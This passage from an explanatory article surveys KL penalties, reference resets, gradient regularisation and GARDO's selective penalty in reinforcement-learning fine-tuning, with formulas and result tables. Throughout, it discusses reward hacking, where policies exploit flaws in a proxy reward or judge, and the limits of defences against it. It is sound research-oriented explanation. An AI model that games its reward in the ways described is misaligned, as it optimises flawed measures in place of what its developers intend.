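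Other developers are divided. According to *Gradient Regularization*, the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, while the Kimi team kept it for stability. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the penalised objective as the one the dominant method optimises. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all leading language models use a KL penalty or constraint. That is no longer true, though some developers still use one. This evidence comes from teams that publish their training methods. Practice is harder to establish for closed models such as OpenAI's o1 reasoning model. The DAPO researchers complained that OpenAI's account of o1 concealed key details.

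### Resetting the reference

NVIDIA replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the model being trained, usually when test scores had stalled or fallen. Each replacement reset the penalty to zero and allowed learning to continue. After one reset, scores on programming tasks recovered from a sharp decline.

The tilting formula gives the long-run effect. Each round multiplies the current probabilities by exp(r/λ), so after k rounds that all reach their best policy,

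π_k(a) is proportional to π0(a)·exp(k·r(a)/λ)

If the trusted policy is reset to the latest learned policy after each round, k rounds with weight λ produce the best policy for a single round with weight λ/k. In the three-action example with λ = 1, the car tailgates 15% of the time after one round, 72% after two and 99.6% after four. Resets therefore remove the long-run limit on how far the policy can move from the original trusted policy, π0. Each reset also replaces the trusted policy with a model that nobody may have examined.

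The final policy can still depend on the route training takes. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains why one long round may go badly even when the original model is good. Suppose the model gives the best answer, with reward 1, a sixth of the time, an answer with reward 0.9 half the time, and answers with reward 0 the rest of the time. Its average reward is 0.62. In the simplest form of training, each answer's score changes by its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. That is 0.06 for the best answer and 0.14 for the second best, so the second best gains faster. As the second best comes to dominate, the best answer becomes rarer and the updates that favour it shrink.

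Huang and colleagues call this *coverage collapse*. They prove that in some tasks where the original model gives the best answer at least a sixth of the time, the number of training steps needed to get within ε of the highest reward grows exponentially with 1/√ε. A fixed KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to let the policy get that close does little until the policy has almost stopped giving the best answer.

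With resets, each round can use a strong penalty because it needs to make only a small improvement. If every round reaches its best policy, the shortfall after t rounds is at most

λ · ln(C) / t

where C is the average number of attempts the original model needs to produce a best answer. With C = 6 and λ = 1, 18 rounds bring the shortfall below 0.1. The team proves similar results for rounds that are only approximately solved, including versions of PPO and GRPO, under the assumption that training adjusts only the weights on fixed features of the text. The theory takes the reward as given. If the highest-scoring answers are hacks, resets help the learner reach those more efficiently too.

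It is therefore surprising that resets have also raised the true reward when the proxy was imperfect. *Gradient Regularization* trained models to summarise online posts and used a larger reward model as the measure of true quality. The table gives the percentage of summaries that the larger model scored above a reference summary.

| Model | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2 | 78.1 |
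| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5 | 82.0 |

In the smallest Pythia model, resetting the reference and using an equivalent lower penalty weight gave similar proxy rewards, but resetting gave a clearly higher true reward. Lowering the weight in steps to λ/2, λ/3 and so on, while keeping the original reference, narrowed the gap but did not close it. This conflicts with the simple reading of Gao and colleagues' result, that only the final distance matters. On a second task, following general instructions, however, resets were slightly better than a fixed reference for one model size and worse for the other two.

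### Gradient regularisation

The team's explanation is that long rounds of training end in *flat* regions, where small changes to the model barely affect the reward. An exploit often works only for a very specific output, so its reward is a narrow peak. *Gradient regularisation* looks for flat regions directly, by maximising

J − γ · ‖gradient of J‖²

where J is the average proxy reward and γ sets the strength. The program computes the gradient, shifts the model slightly in that direction, and computes it again. The difference shows how to make the slope gentler. This raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds in one experiment, which matters little when generating the answers takes 7.4 seconds.

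On the school mathematics problems, gradient regularisation beat both the KL penalty and unpenalised training in all four cases. It reached 56.2% and 75.7% with the exact check, and 41.0% and 67.8% with the judge. On general instructions, the largest model won 59.2% of comparisons against reference answers with gradient regularisation, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% with neither.

The mathematical argument assumes that actions vary continuously and that the true reward changes smoothly, which is more realistic for steering angles than for sentences. The method doesn't protect against an error that covers a broad region, such as a judge that scores all long answers too highly. It can replace the KL penalty as a defence against some exploits, but it doesn't keep behaviour familiar, because it doesn't use a nominal policy.

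### Penalising only doubtful samples

GARDO keeps the KL penalty but applies it only where the reward looks unreliable. For each image, it compares the share of the current batch that the image beats on the training reward with the average share it beats on two other scoring models. An image that beats 95% of the batch on legible text, the training reward, but only 20% on the other scores has a gap of 75 percentage points. GARDO penalises roughly the 10% of images with the largest gaps. It also resets the reference once the divergence passes a threshold, and gives more credit to good images that differ from the rest of their group.

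The table compares training for legible text with training for correctly arranged objects. HPSv3, a model of how much people like an image, was not used in training.

| Training method | Text score | HPSv3 | Objects score | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| Penalty on every image, weight 0.01 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
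| Selective penalty with resets | 0.91 | 9.22 | 0.95 | 8.61 |
| The same, with credit for variety | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

The selective penalty recovered nearly all of the training score lost under the uniform one, but quality, as measured by HPSv3, was lower than under the uniform penalty in both tasks. With the extra credit for variety, quality returned to the original level for text but stayed below it for objects. He and colleagues also report good results on the two scoring models used to decide which images to penalise, but those results are not independent evidence.

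The selection works only if the other scoring models do not share the reward's mistakes. If all three overrate the same kind of image, the gap stays small and the program applies no penalty. A uniform penalty would still discourage such images if the original model rarely produced them.
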